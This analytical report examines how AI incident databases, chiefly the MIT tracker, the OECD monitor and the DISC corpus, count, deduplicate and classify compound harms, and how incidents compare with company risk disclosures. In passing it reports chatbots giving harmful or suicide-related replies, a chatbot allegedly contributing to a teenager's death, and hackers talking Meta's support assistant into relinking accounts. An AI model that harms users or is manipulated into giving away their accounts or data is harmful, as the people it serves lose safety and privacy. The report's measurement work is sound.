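The distances between levels are also unknown. Suppose incident A causes catastrophic physical harm and nothing else, while incident B causes harm at level 2 in six categories. On the thirteen-category scale, their sums are:

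$$\text{A: } 5 + 12 \times 1 = 17, \qquad \text{B: } 6 \times 2 + 7 \times 1 = 19.$$

Adding the ratings makes B look worse than A, the catastrophe. If each level instead represented ten times as much harm as the one below, with values from 1 to 10,000, A would score 10,012 and B only 67. Both sets of numbers put the levels in the same order, and the scale gives no basis for choosing between them.

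The ratings for an incident with no reported harm still add up to 10 on the original scale and 13 on the current one, because "negligible" includes the absence of harm. Overlapping categories would inflate the sum further by counting the same harm more than once.

Counting the incidents that reach a given level in one category, such as severe financial loss, avoids these problems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page lists only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental damage. This count is a poor measure of AI's effect on the environment, because the scale rates separate incidents and excludes harm that builds up gradually.

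The tracker's website also lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. This is safer than adding the ratings, but it still treats a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for physical harm. It works well for finding serious incidents to read, but less well for measuring whether AI harm is getting worse.

### Which groups suffer harm together

*From Incidents to Insights* sorts those harmed in 962 AIID incidents into eight overlapping groups. The coders checked each other's labels. The public suffered harm in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%.

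The study found that vulnerable people often appeared in the same incidents as users or the public. When they appeared with users, the two labels tended to describe different people. For example, when the Russian company Yandex released a chatbot that gave racist and violent replies, the incident harmed users who saw the replies and members of marginalised groups who might never have used the chatbot. The labels for vulnerable people and the public often described the same person, such as a child harmed at school, who is vulnerable because of her age and cannot avoid being there.

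Coders of compound harms face the same ambiguity, because an incident with both injury and financial loss may have harmed one person in both ways or two people in one way each. Linking each harm to a victim, rather than listing harms for the whole incident, would distinguish these cases.

The Jaccard index, which the study used to measure these overlaps, needs a baseline, because common groups will sometimes appear together by chance. If harm to the public and harm to vulnerable people were unrelated, the expected value would be

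$$\frac{0.39 \times 0.34}{0.39 + 0.34 - 0.39 \times 0.34} \approx 0.22.$$

Only a value clearly above 0.22 would suggest that the two tend to occur together. Analysts could apply the same calculation to the tracker's severity profiles to find which harms occur together more often than chance predicts.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) codes 499 publicly reported incidents by the harms, the failures that led to them and the people affected, and measures how these were related. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the AI system, so a database that recorded only harm to users would leave these people out.

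### Choosing categories by vote

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that AI developers describe with 869 incidents from the AIID. They had a language model classify a short description of each incident three times using the MIT domains. To deal with the model's inconsistency, they kept only the categories that appeared at least twice.

More than one category can be kept only if the model may give several in each answer. For example, if it answers "malicious actors and privacy" twice and "malicious actors and misinformation" once, malicious actors and privacy are kept and misinformation is dropped.

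Voting favours the most obvious category. If the model assigns a category with probability $p$ each time, and the three attempts are independent, the chance of keeping it is $3p^2 - 2p^3$. A category that the model assigns 90% of the time is kept in 97% of cases, while one that it assigns 30% of the time is kept in 22%. Voting therefore helps remove random errors, but it also removes secondary harms that the model assigns only occasionally, and it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

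Rao and colleagues also tested their method on risks that researchers had already classified by hand. The model chose the same domain as the researchers for 83% of them. Many of the apparent mistakes were on risks that fit several domains. For example, one risk described AI-generated content that could spread false information, discriminate and leak private data. The researchers had filed it under discrimination and the model chose misinformation, and both are reasonable. When a case fits several categories but the answer key allows only one, some correct answers will count as errors.

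The incidents have also been through the tracker's classification, which makes it possible to compare two codings that use the same domains. The shares for the tracker's labels in this table are calculated from the 988 incidents on the AIID's site:

| Domain | Tracker's labels, 988 incidents | Rao and colleagues, 869 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 29% | 22% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 24% |
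| Discrimination and toxicity | 22% | 27% |
| Misinformation | 11% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 8% |
| The other two domains | 4% | 6% |

Malicious use ranks first in the tracker's labels but third in Rao and colleagues' coding, where discrimination and toxicity ranks first. Rao and colleagues' share for discrimination and toxicity corresponds to about 235 incidents, but only 219 have that label in the tracker's larger and later set. Unless editors removed incidents in between, the two methods must have put some of the same incidents in different domains, so new incidents cannot explain the whole difference. The tracker's labels are based on full news reports and Rao and colleagues' on short descriptions, and the teams also used different language models and instructions. Running both methods on the same incidents, and changing the text, model or instructions one at a time, would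 show which mattered most.

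## The OECD monitor: how news reports become incidents and harms

Editors at the AIID decide which news reports belong to the same incident. In the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, software makes that decision and chooses the harm types, so the monitor can cover far more news. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, while the AIID had 1,460 incidents. By December 2026, OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's home page, listed about 19,500 entries. An entry can have several harm types, so it can record all the harms of a compound incident. But the software often splits one incident into several entries, so the same harm can be counted more than once in the totals.

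### From news articles to entries

The current process dates from November 2024, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into clusters called events. The monitor takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day, and puts them through four steps:

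1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
2. The same models classify each article in the event, this time from its content. The event takes the most common classification among its articles. If two out of three articles describe a hazard, an event that began as an incident becomes a hazard.
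3. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from the highest-ranked outlets and writes the title, summary and other details, including the harm types.
4. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the event becomes a new entry.

To compare summaries, the software turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the cosine similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

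$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Summaries with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated ones score much lower.

The vote in step 2 decides whether an event is an incident, not which harms it caused, but it can still affect the harm totals. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian and most of the articles discuss what such robots might do in future, those articles could outvote the ones that report the injury. A chart restricted to incidents would then leave the injury out.

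Harm types depend on even fewer articles. If the three articles were chosen at random and a fraction $q$ of the coverage mentioned a second harm, the chance that at least one of them mentioned it would be $1-(1-q)^3$. A harm mentioned in half the coverage would reach the model 88% of the time, but one mentioned in a tenth of it would do so only 27% of the time. The real selection favours popular outlets, so harms that only local or specialist publications report are especially easy to miss. The model also assigns the harm types when it creates the entry, so they don't include harms that emerge later.

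### Several harm types per entry

The monitor's older system, described in OECD's *Event Registry data*, allowed only one harm type per incident, although it allowed several groups of victims. A model chose the labels after reading the sentence that mentioned the incident and the two sentences after it. It chose the same harm type as the human annotators on 57% of test examples, and the same severity level on 76%. Some of the disagreements about harm type were probably over compound incidents, where the model and the annotators chose different harms that had both occurred.

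The old list of harm types also had no category for environmental harm. A chart that spans November 2024 could therefore show a jump in some harms solely because of the new rule. The OECD is recoding older entries with the current method, which should remove this break once finished.

The 20 latest entries on the home page in early December 2026 give an idea of how often the model now assigns more than one type of harm. Seven entries had two types, twelve had one and one had none, an average of 1.3 per entry. For example, an entry about data centres that displace American farmland is labelled with both economic and environmental harm.

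Three of the seven entries with two harm types were hazards. One was a warning from Denmark's central bank about AI-driven cyberattacks, which was labeled with economic harm and harm to the public interest even though neither had happened. Hazards made up more than a third of all entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them, so a count of actual harm must exclude them.

The monitor's charts show the number of entries over time, and users can filter them by harm type. The methodology does not explain how the filter treats an entry with two harm types. If it returns every entry with the selected harm, as such filters usually do, each filtered chart shows an any-mention count, and the harm-type counts for the 20 entries above would add up to 26. Users could check this by comparing the sum of the harm-type counts with the unfiltered total.

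When the OECD launched the monitor, it also described summary statistics for the number of articles. These measure media attention, since a death reported by 60 newspapers counts 60 times.

### One death in several entries

The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. Step 4 should catch some of these, but lawsuits and official inquiries often come months after the harm, and a summary of a court hearing may not look much like a summary of the original event.

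Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. The AIID has one record of the case, which appears in Japanese as AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1192* (2025), and its editors dated the incident to the day he died. The OECD monitor has at least three entries:

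- OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) covers the lawsuit and has two harm types, death and psychological harm.
- OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) covers OpenAI's reply in November, in which the company denied responsibility. Its only harm type is death.
- OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) covers his mother's call for stricter rules on chatbots in April 2026.

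A fourth entry, OECD's *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025), combines the deaths of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old (apparently Raine). An any-mention count for 2025 would therefore include his death at least twice. It would also place the death in August or later, because the monitor dates entries by when the news appeared, not when the harm occurred.

The software can label a follow-up story "complementary information", meaning an update or background to an earlier incident. In the November entry, it gave this label to at least two articles about OpenAI's reply, and to one about Christmas advertising that has nothing to do with the death. But it classified most of the other articles as reports of an incident, so under the voting rule the whole event counted as an incident.

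Splitting an incident can affect the harm totals in different ways. Suppose an AI system injures a worker, and a lawsuit months later reveals that it also violated his rights. The table shows some of the possible results:

| How the monitor records the case | Entries | Injury count | Rights count | Compound entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry with both harms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One entry with the injury only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
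| Two entries with one harm each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two entries, the second with both harms | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row is correct. In the third, both harm totals are right, but the compound incident is counted as two simple ones. In the fourth, one injury is counted twice because the report of the lawsuit repeats it.

The growth equation for captured shares can include this error. Let $d_k$ be the average number of entries that record harm $k$ for each real incident with that harm. The measured count is then $d_k A_k$, and measured growth is real growth multiplied by the factor by which $d_k$ changes. Captured share can't exceed 1, but $d_k$ can be much larger. It will rise if more victims go to court or if newspapers follow their cases for longer. Deaths probably have a higher $d_k$ than financial losses because journalists return to them more often, so the ranking of harms can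 be wrong as well as their trends.

The software can also combine events that should be separate. One entry from 1 December 2026 covers both a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain and a real cyberattack on the Canadian government. The Canadian attack also seems to have its own entry with the same date. Counting entries would give two incidents, although only one break-in had real victims.

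### How 77 entries became three cases

Mengesha and colleagues found how large the effect of such errors can be when they searched for chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. Since the OECD monitor doesn't allow bulk downloads, they exported its results in batches of up to 100. They filtered for American entries about chatbots or content generation that involved death, physical injury or psychological harm. The filter relies on the monitor's labels, so it would miss a case the software had labelled only as economic harm.

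The researchers found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, which are articles about a general pattern rather than a particular case, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The three 2025 cases involved four instances of harm because one was a murder-suicide. The researchers do not report how many of the 74 entries they removed for 2025 were duplicates and how many were composites.

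Removing composite entries, which cover several cases at once, can also remove victims from the count. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) covers seven lawsuits, which together allege four suicides, severe mental health crises and financial ruin. An analyst who discards this entry also discards any of those people who have no entry of their own. But keeping every composite entry can count the same people twice. OECD's *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action* (2025) has the same date as the first entry and probably covers some of the same families.

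The AIID had fewer duplicates, but its totals depended heavily on composites. Of its 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests that had produced harmful replies and three were composites. Two of the composites, an OpenAI statement about users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts and a study of harmful chatbot characters, accounted for nearly all the harm counted for that year. The table compares these figures with the researchers' estimates for all American conversations:

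| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD entries that match | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID entries that match | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID instances of harm | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | over 5,000 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

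Every measure of harm rose, but by such different amounts that none of the database figures is a usable estimate of growth. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases only to set a minimum, since the true amount of harm can't be lower than what has been recorded. This works for individual cases but not for raw OECD entries, because 77 entries may represent fewer than 77 victims.

### Separating harm from exposure

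In the last two rows of the table, harmful conversations are the harm, and all conversations about self-harm are the exposure, or opportunity for harm. Dividing the growth in one by the growth in the other gives the change in harm per conversation:

$$\frac{4/2.4}{12/4} \approx \frac{1.7}{3} \approx 0.56$$

Harm per conversation therefore fell by almost half, even though the total rose.

No public source gives either number directly. To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who increased from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% were American, then used ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic to scale the figure up to all chatbots. By this estimate, weekly American users grew from 34 million to 243 million over the period. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations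 with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to every month and to every company's chatbot.

To estimate harm, they needed the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. They used OpenAI's test results for successive models to estimate that share at 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by these percentages, so errors in the number of users largely cancel out when harm is divided by exposure. Harm per conversation is 60% for 2024, the rate assumed for the whole year, and averages 33% for 2025. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used challenging conversations, so the true rate of bad responses may have been lower in both years.

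Several other assumptions could affect the result:

- **Other companies' chatbots** respond badly as often as ChatGPT does. This matters more in 2025, when ChatGPT had a smaller share of users.
- **The 0.15% figure**, from October 2025, also holds for early 2024. If users became more willing to confide in chatbots, exposure grew by more than three times.
- **All conversations count equally**, whatever the user's age. Some platforms let users talk to fictional characters that tend to agree with them. These platforms are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known deaths.
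- **Each weekly user** who discusses self-harm has one such conversation. Some will have several, and one that lasts for more than a week may count more than once.

The researchers gave each estimate a 95% range, from half to twice the estimate for harm and within a factor of 1.5 in either direction for exposure. They then drew random values from these ranges many times. In 58.6% of the draws the result was "mitigating", meaning that exposure rose but harm per exposure fell. In 9.8% it was "escalating", meaning that both rose, and the remaining 31.6% could not be classified. Among the draws that could be classified, harm per exposure fell in about six out of seven.

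These probabilities are only as reliable as the ranges, which the researchers chose by judgement. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although one estimate was calculated from the other. An error in the rate of bad responses would directly change harm per conversation, but an error in the 0.15% figure would not, because it would change both estimates by the same proportion. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium.

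The method is harder to apply to deliberate harm because criminals do not disclose how many people they try to deceive, and failed attempts usually go unreported. The researchers could not classify the trends for deepfake scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks. They could classify the trend for voice-cloning fraud only by using a population much larger than the number of people fraudsters had targeted.

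Each harm in a compound incident may need its own measure of exposure. If a chatbot leaks personal details and a thief then empties a customer's account, exposure for the leak might be the number of conversations that contain personal data, while exposure for the theft might be the number of bank accounts. An analyst can calculate both rates only if the record includes both harms.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

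The OECD's denominator is the number of AI-related events in the news, which is much easier to obtain. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD reported that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all detected AI events (OECD, 2026). By December, incidents had fallen as a share of AI news, according to the monitor's home page. Users can switch the chart to show this percentage.

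If newspapers publish twice as many stories about AI, they will probably report more incidents even if AI systems cause no more harm. Measuring incidents as a percentage of all AI events removes much of that effect. It also reduces the effect of duplicates, since splitting a story about harm adds to both the number of incidents and the number of events. But it removes the effect of duplicates completely only if stories about harm are split as often as other AI stories, and they are probably split more often because of long court cases.

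However, news about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI events a day are incidents, a share of 1%. If a wave of product launches and stock market listings raises the number of events to 2,000, and incidents rise to 15, the share drops to 0.75% although incidents have increased by half. A stable or falling share is therefore weak evidence that AI is becoming safer. The share itself is also uncertain, because the OECD gives the number of incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, which would be 1% or 3% of the events it analyses.

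The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also compares subjects within the monitor, sorting the news reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It found that some themes received a growing share of coverage, some a declining share, and others intermittent attention. As with the risk categories in the MIT tracker, a theme's share can fall while its number of incidents rises.

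### A field for each harm

Asking people to report incidents directly would make the monitor less dependent on news coverage. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 questions for such reports, seven of them compulsory. Harm type is one of the compulsory questions, and the person submitting the report can select as many options as apply. The options are broadly the OECD's seven harm types from 2024 plus "other", with critical infrastructure added to the public interest category. The OECD is developing a way for the public to submit reports in this format.

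OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* says the victim in the fake Brad Pitt case lost 830,000 euros and mentions the emotional toll. A reporter could select economic and psychological harm, then enter the loss in an optional field for quantifying the damage. That field covers deaths, injuries, economic losses, compensation and the number of people affected, but not distress. The severity rating applies to the whole incident, so an analyst could not tell whether the reporter considered the financial loss or the distress more serious.

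Some harms appear twice on the form. Violations of rights are a harm type but also have a separate checkbox, as do effects on critical infrastructure. If a reporter ticks the checkbox and forgets the harm type, the total depends on which field the analyst counts.

In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (January 2025) proposed a separate field for each of eight types of harm: physical, environmental, property, psychological, reputational, economic, legal or regulatory, and human rights. They found that the AIID's basic record had none of these fields. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies, had five, all except property, psychological and human rights harm.

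Separate fields and a list with several selections can hold the same information, but an unselected harm on a list is ambiguous because the reporter may have ruled it out or never considered it. Separate fields can distinguish the two if each requires an answer of yes, no or unknown. Agarwal and Nene define what each field covers but do not specify which answers it should accept. They also include only one severity field for the whole incident.

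Their definitions would artificially turn some incidents into compound ones. Legal or regulatory harm includes any legal consequence of an incident, so every incident that led to a lawsuit would gain an extra harm. Adam Raine's death in April 2025, for example, would have gained one with the lawsuit that August. Their taxonomy also lists penalties for non-compliance under economic harm and fines for breaches of data protection law under legal harm, so a single fine could count as two harms. Restricting the fields to damage that victims suffered would avoid both problems.

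Neither form has a field for linking a report to an earlier one about the same incident. Even if the list of harms were perfect, a lawsuit filed months after an injury could still enter the database as a second incident.

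## A corpus of 9,001 incidents with one risk type each

Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies warn investors about the risks that later cause AI incidents. They used software and a language model to remove duplicates from three whole databases: the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD monitor. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates from only one narrow set of search results. Allmendinger's coders recorded every harm type in an incident but only one risk type, and the study's main results depend on that single label.

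### Merging the three databases

Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,872 come from the AIID and AIAAIC, and 6,129 come from the OECD monitor alone. The merging took five steps:

1. Software joined records that shared an AIID identifier or a link to the same article.
2. The model read a summary of each remaining OECD event and kept it only if harm had occurred and an AI system had played a part in it.
3. Software grouped records that were dated within 45 days of each other and had similar wording.
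4. The model divided each group into incidents, but could not merge two records from the AIID or AIAAIC, whose editors had already kept them separate.
5. The model checked similar pairs of AIID and AIAAIC records, and groups that step 4 might have split by mistake. If it judged a pair to be the same incident, it judged the pair twice more without seeing its first answer, and the majority decided.

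Later lawsuits and investigations count as part of the original incident, but the 45-day limit makes them hard to match to it. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the date on the record and the date the harm began, the median gap was 117 days. In Adam Raine's case, the AIID's date is about four months earlier than the first OECD entry's. Unless the two records cite the same article, the software may never compare them.

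Looser matching has worse consequences. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into incidents. In early experiments, it put two reports together whenever both matched a third, and got one cluster of more than 260,000 reports. It then required every report in a cluster to match every other. On test data, this stricter rule produced 476 clusters from 351 real incidents, 36% too many. Allmendinger and colleagues also preferred missed merges to wrong ones, so their total of 9,001 is more likely to be too high than too low.

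### Six rules for choosing a risk type

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 coded each incident from the database records and the full text of the linked articles. It had to support each label with an exact quotation. Harms alleged in a lawsuit counted as reported, but harms that people only feared did not.

For the risk type, the model chose one of the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The codebook has six rules for close calls, which coders apply in order:

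1. If a person deliberately used AI to do harm, the incident belongs to the malicious actors domain. If the system failed or misbehaved on its own, it belongs to the misinformation or system safety domain.
2. Harm aimed at specific victims is fraud and targeted manipulation (4.3). Harm aimed at a population or at public opinion is disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (4.1).
3. Exposure of personal data is a privacy compromise (2.1). An attack on the AI system itself is a security failure (2.2), even if personal data leaked as a result.
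4. Wrong information that misled someone is false information (3.1). A wrong action, such as a car crash, is a lack of capability or robustness (7.3).
5. A biased decision or portrayal is discrimination (1.1). Measurably lower accuracy for one group is unequal performance (1.3).
6. Fabricated political media is disinformation (4.1) if a campaign, network, state or named political group made or spread it. A single fake with no identified source is false information (3.1).

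The table applies the first three rules to variations on the leak and theft used as an example in earlier sections:

| What happened | Deciding rule | Risk type | Harm types |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot shows a customer's details to a stranger, who empties her account | 3 | Privacy compromise (2.1) | Rights, economic |
| A thief tricks the chatbot into revealing her details and empties her account | 3 | Security failure (2.2) | Rights, economic |
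| A thief gets the details from her with a cloned voice and empties her account | 1 and 2 | Fraud (4.3) | Rights, economic |

The customer loses her privacy and her money in each case, but only the first case counts as a privacy risk. If thieves stopped relying on accidental leaks and started attacking chatbots, the number of incidents classed as privacy risks would fall even if just as many people had their data exposed. Counting by harm type would show that the victims were no better off.

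The order of the rules doesn't settle every case. In April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. They acted deliberately, so a literal reading of rule 1 would put the incident in the malicious actors domain, but Allmendinger and colleagues classify it as a security failure. That makes sense if rule 1 covers only people who use AI as a tool and not those who attack someone else's system, but the rule doesn't include that exception.

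Coders recorded two harm types for the Meta incident, economic and reputational. The codebook places privacy compromises under human or fundamental rights, but the coders did not record that type, even though hackers got into people's accounts. Perhaps the articles did not show that the hackers had read anything private. Even when a field allows several values, which ones are recorded depends on how much evidence coders require for each.

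The six rules also do not cover every combination. The 24 risk types form 276 possible pairs, and most of the rules separate neighbouring categories. Suppose a hiring tool ranks women lower than men and also exposes applicants' files. No rule covers the choice between discrimination and privacy, so the coder must use the risk on which the material centres, and the label then depends on what journalists emphasised.

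### How these rules compare with those for death certificates

Rule 3 resembles the ICD rule that moved so many pneumonia deaths to other causes. In the National Center for Health Statistics' *Instructions for Classifying the Underlying Cause of Death, 2026* (2026), one certificate lists pneumonia on the top line, with heart failure and a narrowed heart valve below it. Coders first select the heart failure, then replace it with the narrowed valve that obviously caused it. Rule 3 likewise replaces a data leak with the attack that caused it. Rule 1 also has a parallel in violent deaths, where coders record the circumstances of the violence, not the injury, as the underlying cause.

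However, coders of deaths can consult published tables of which conditions cause which, and may replace a condition in this way only if the causal link is beyond doubt. Coders of AI incidents have no such tables and must judge from the articles.

The ICD rules also have a more predictable fallback, which is to select the first condition listed if nothing else on the certificate could have led to it. For example, a doctor might write "pernicious anemia and gangrene of foot" on the top line and atherosclerosis (hardened arteries) below. Atherosclerosis can cause gangrene but not this kind of anaemia, so coders select the anaemia. The choice may not be very informative, but two coders should agree on it. They are less likely to agree on an article's main risk.

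Unlike people who code causes of death, Allmendinger and colleagues keep no record of the risk types they did not choose, so anyone who wants to apply the rules in a different order has to go back to the sources.

### Comparing incidents with company filings

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed AI systems involved in incidents. They classified the AI risks in these filings into the same 24 types.

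Most of the 9,001 incidents could not be compared with filings. No SEC-registered company was involved in 6,771 of them, and another 329 lacked a suitable filing before or after the incident. The remaining 1,901 fell into four groups:

| Group | When filings disclosed the risk type | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
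| Dropped | Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. This incident counts as covered because Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned harmful content in its filings both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. This incident counts as missed because neither filing disclosed its risk type.

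The 1,901 incidents matched to filings are not typical of the whole corpus. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, mainly because the records often name no company or other organisation that provided or deployed the system. System safety accounts for 13% of all incidents and 30% of the matched ones. The ranking of risks would therefore differ between the two sets even if every label were correct.

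A passage in a filing can have several risk types, but an incident has only one. Suppose an attack on a chatbot is both a security failure and a fraud, and the coder labels it a security failure. If the company had warned only about fraud, the incident counts as missed. If it had warned only about security, the incident counts as covered, even though the company didn't warn investors about the fraud risk.

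Allmendinger and colleagues also shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year 1,000 times. The overall share of incidents with a previously disclosed risk stayed at 45%, as expected, because the shuffle keeps each company's mix of labels and its filings change little within a year. Individual categories changed much more. The share for social system harms, which cover disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and the centralisation of power, rose from 1% to 29%. Which label each incident gets therefore matters more for comparisons between categories than for the total. A new selection rule could also change the mix of labels, which the shuffle did not test.

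### What happens with coarser categories

To see how much the results depended on having 24 risk types, Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison at two coarser levels. With the seven MIT domains, a filing counts as disclosing an incident's risk if it mentions any risk type in the same domain. At the coarsest level, a filing that mentions any AI harm counts. The table gives the percentage of incidents missed:

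| Level of matching | All matched incidents | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

System failures here are security failures, false information and a lack of capability or robustness. Using 24 types instead of seven domains leaves the missed share of system failures unchanged but lowers the missed share of social system harms by 40 percentage points.

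This is because each domain combines a social system harm with risks that companies often disclose. Damage to the information ecosystem shares a domain with false information, so a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers counts as disclosing both. Disinformation and surveillance share a domain with cyberattacks and fraud, and the centralisation of power shares one with job losses and the devaluation of creative work. Social system harms make up 9% of the matched incidents, but they account for about 67 of the 146 incidents that no longer count as missed when the seven domains are used (calculated from the published figures).

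Allmendinger and colleagues prefer the 24 types because they are the coarsest level that keeps these harms separate. If incidents were instead matched to the 1,725 individual risks that the MIT repository draws on, most would have no exact match, because companies often describe AI risks in a single general sentence.

Two language models were also used to check whether matching by risk type found relevant passages. Each read the passages matched to 94 covered incidents and found that the passage described the harm in 89 cases. One model rated 43 of those 89 descriptions as only general, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". One of the mismatches paired poorly performing robots in a Tesla factory with warnings about Tesla's cars, because both involved a lack of robustness. The check supports the matches, but it did not include missed incidents, so it could not find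 cases where the company had disclosed a second risk that the incident's label left out.

The reason for using 24 types is convincing, since a warning about chatbot errors does not cover the survival of independent newspapers. Companies also miss social system harms more often than system failures at every level. But the difference shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then 13, so its size depends heavily on the categories.

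### Agreement on one label

The three levels differ in how fine their categories are, but each incident still has only one risk type. Merging security and privacy into one domain would not add a fraud label to an attack that also involved fraud. The test therefore cannot show how recording several risks per incident would change the results.

Coder agreement can't show this either. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. Its Cohen's kappa with the first model was 0.88–0.90 for risk type, 0.76–0.83 for who suffered the harm and 0.73–0.80 for where the harm arose. On 100 incidents, the first model and a human coder had a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. These high scores suggest that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently.

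Two coders who follow rule 3 will agree that a thief's attack on a chatbot is a security failure, no matter how much privacy or money the customer loses, so their agreement does not show that the other harms were minor. The published agreement scores also leave out harm type, the field that records several harms.

*RiskNet* gives an idea of how much harder it is to assign several labels. Experts reviewed labels that a language model had proposed for 2,285 incidents, each with one or more MIT domains and subdomains. Their kappa was 0.74, which is not directly comparable with the scores above because it also covered other labels.

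Zhang and colleagues then trained models on these labels. The model they used for the full dataset had an F1 score of 0.67 for domains and 0.58 for subdomains. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. The subdomain score fell to 0.37 when rare subdomains counted as much as common ones. The model's accuracy for subdomains was 93%, but accuracy also counts every label the model correctly left off. If incidents had an average of 1.5 labels out of 25, a model that assigned no labels would be 94% accurate.

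### How to test the effect of several labels

Allmendinger and colleagues released their data as the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus (DISC), along with the codebooks, written as prompts. Some tests need no new coding because the data already lists every harm type for each incident. An analyst could count the incidents with at least two harm types and check whether companies miss the risks of these compound incidents more often than those of incidents with only one. Comparing harm types with risk types would also show how many rights violations occur in incidents labeled as, for example, fraud or security failure.

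Testing several risk types per incident would require new coding. The prompt for company filings already calls for every risk type in a passage, with one marked as primary, so a researcher could adapt the incident prompt to do the same. Keeping the existing label as the primary one would ensure that only the number of labels changed. The researcher would have to collect many of the articles again, because DISC contains only short excerpts from news reports.

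Let $p_i$ be the primary risk type of incident $i$, $R_i$ the set of all its risk types, and $D_i$ the set of risk types that the companies involved disclosed before or after it. An incident currently counts as missed if $p_i \notin D_i$. With several labels, there are at least two ways to count:

- Under a lenient rule, an incident is missed only if the companies disclosed none of its risks, so $R_i \cap D_i = \varnothing$. Adding labels can then only lower the missed share.
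- Under a strict rule, an incident is missed if the companies left out any of its risks, so $R_i \not\subseteq D_i$. Adding labels can then only raise the share.

The published results already limit what the missed share could be under the lenient rule. In 26% of matched incidents, the companies disclosed no AI harm, so extra labels could not produce a match. The missed share must therefore be between 26% and 50% overall, and between 33% and 98% for social system harms. Under the strict rule, the overall share would be at least 50%.

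An analyst could also count fractions of incidents. When Allmendinger and colleagues report results by company, they divide each incident equally among the companies responsible, so that it counts only once. An analyst could divide each incident among its risk types in the same way and add up the fractions that the companies never disclosed.

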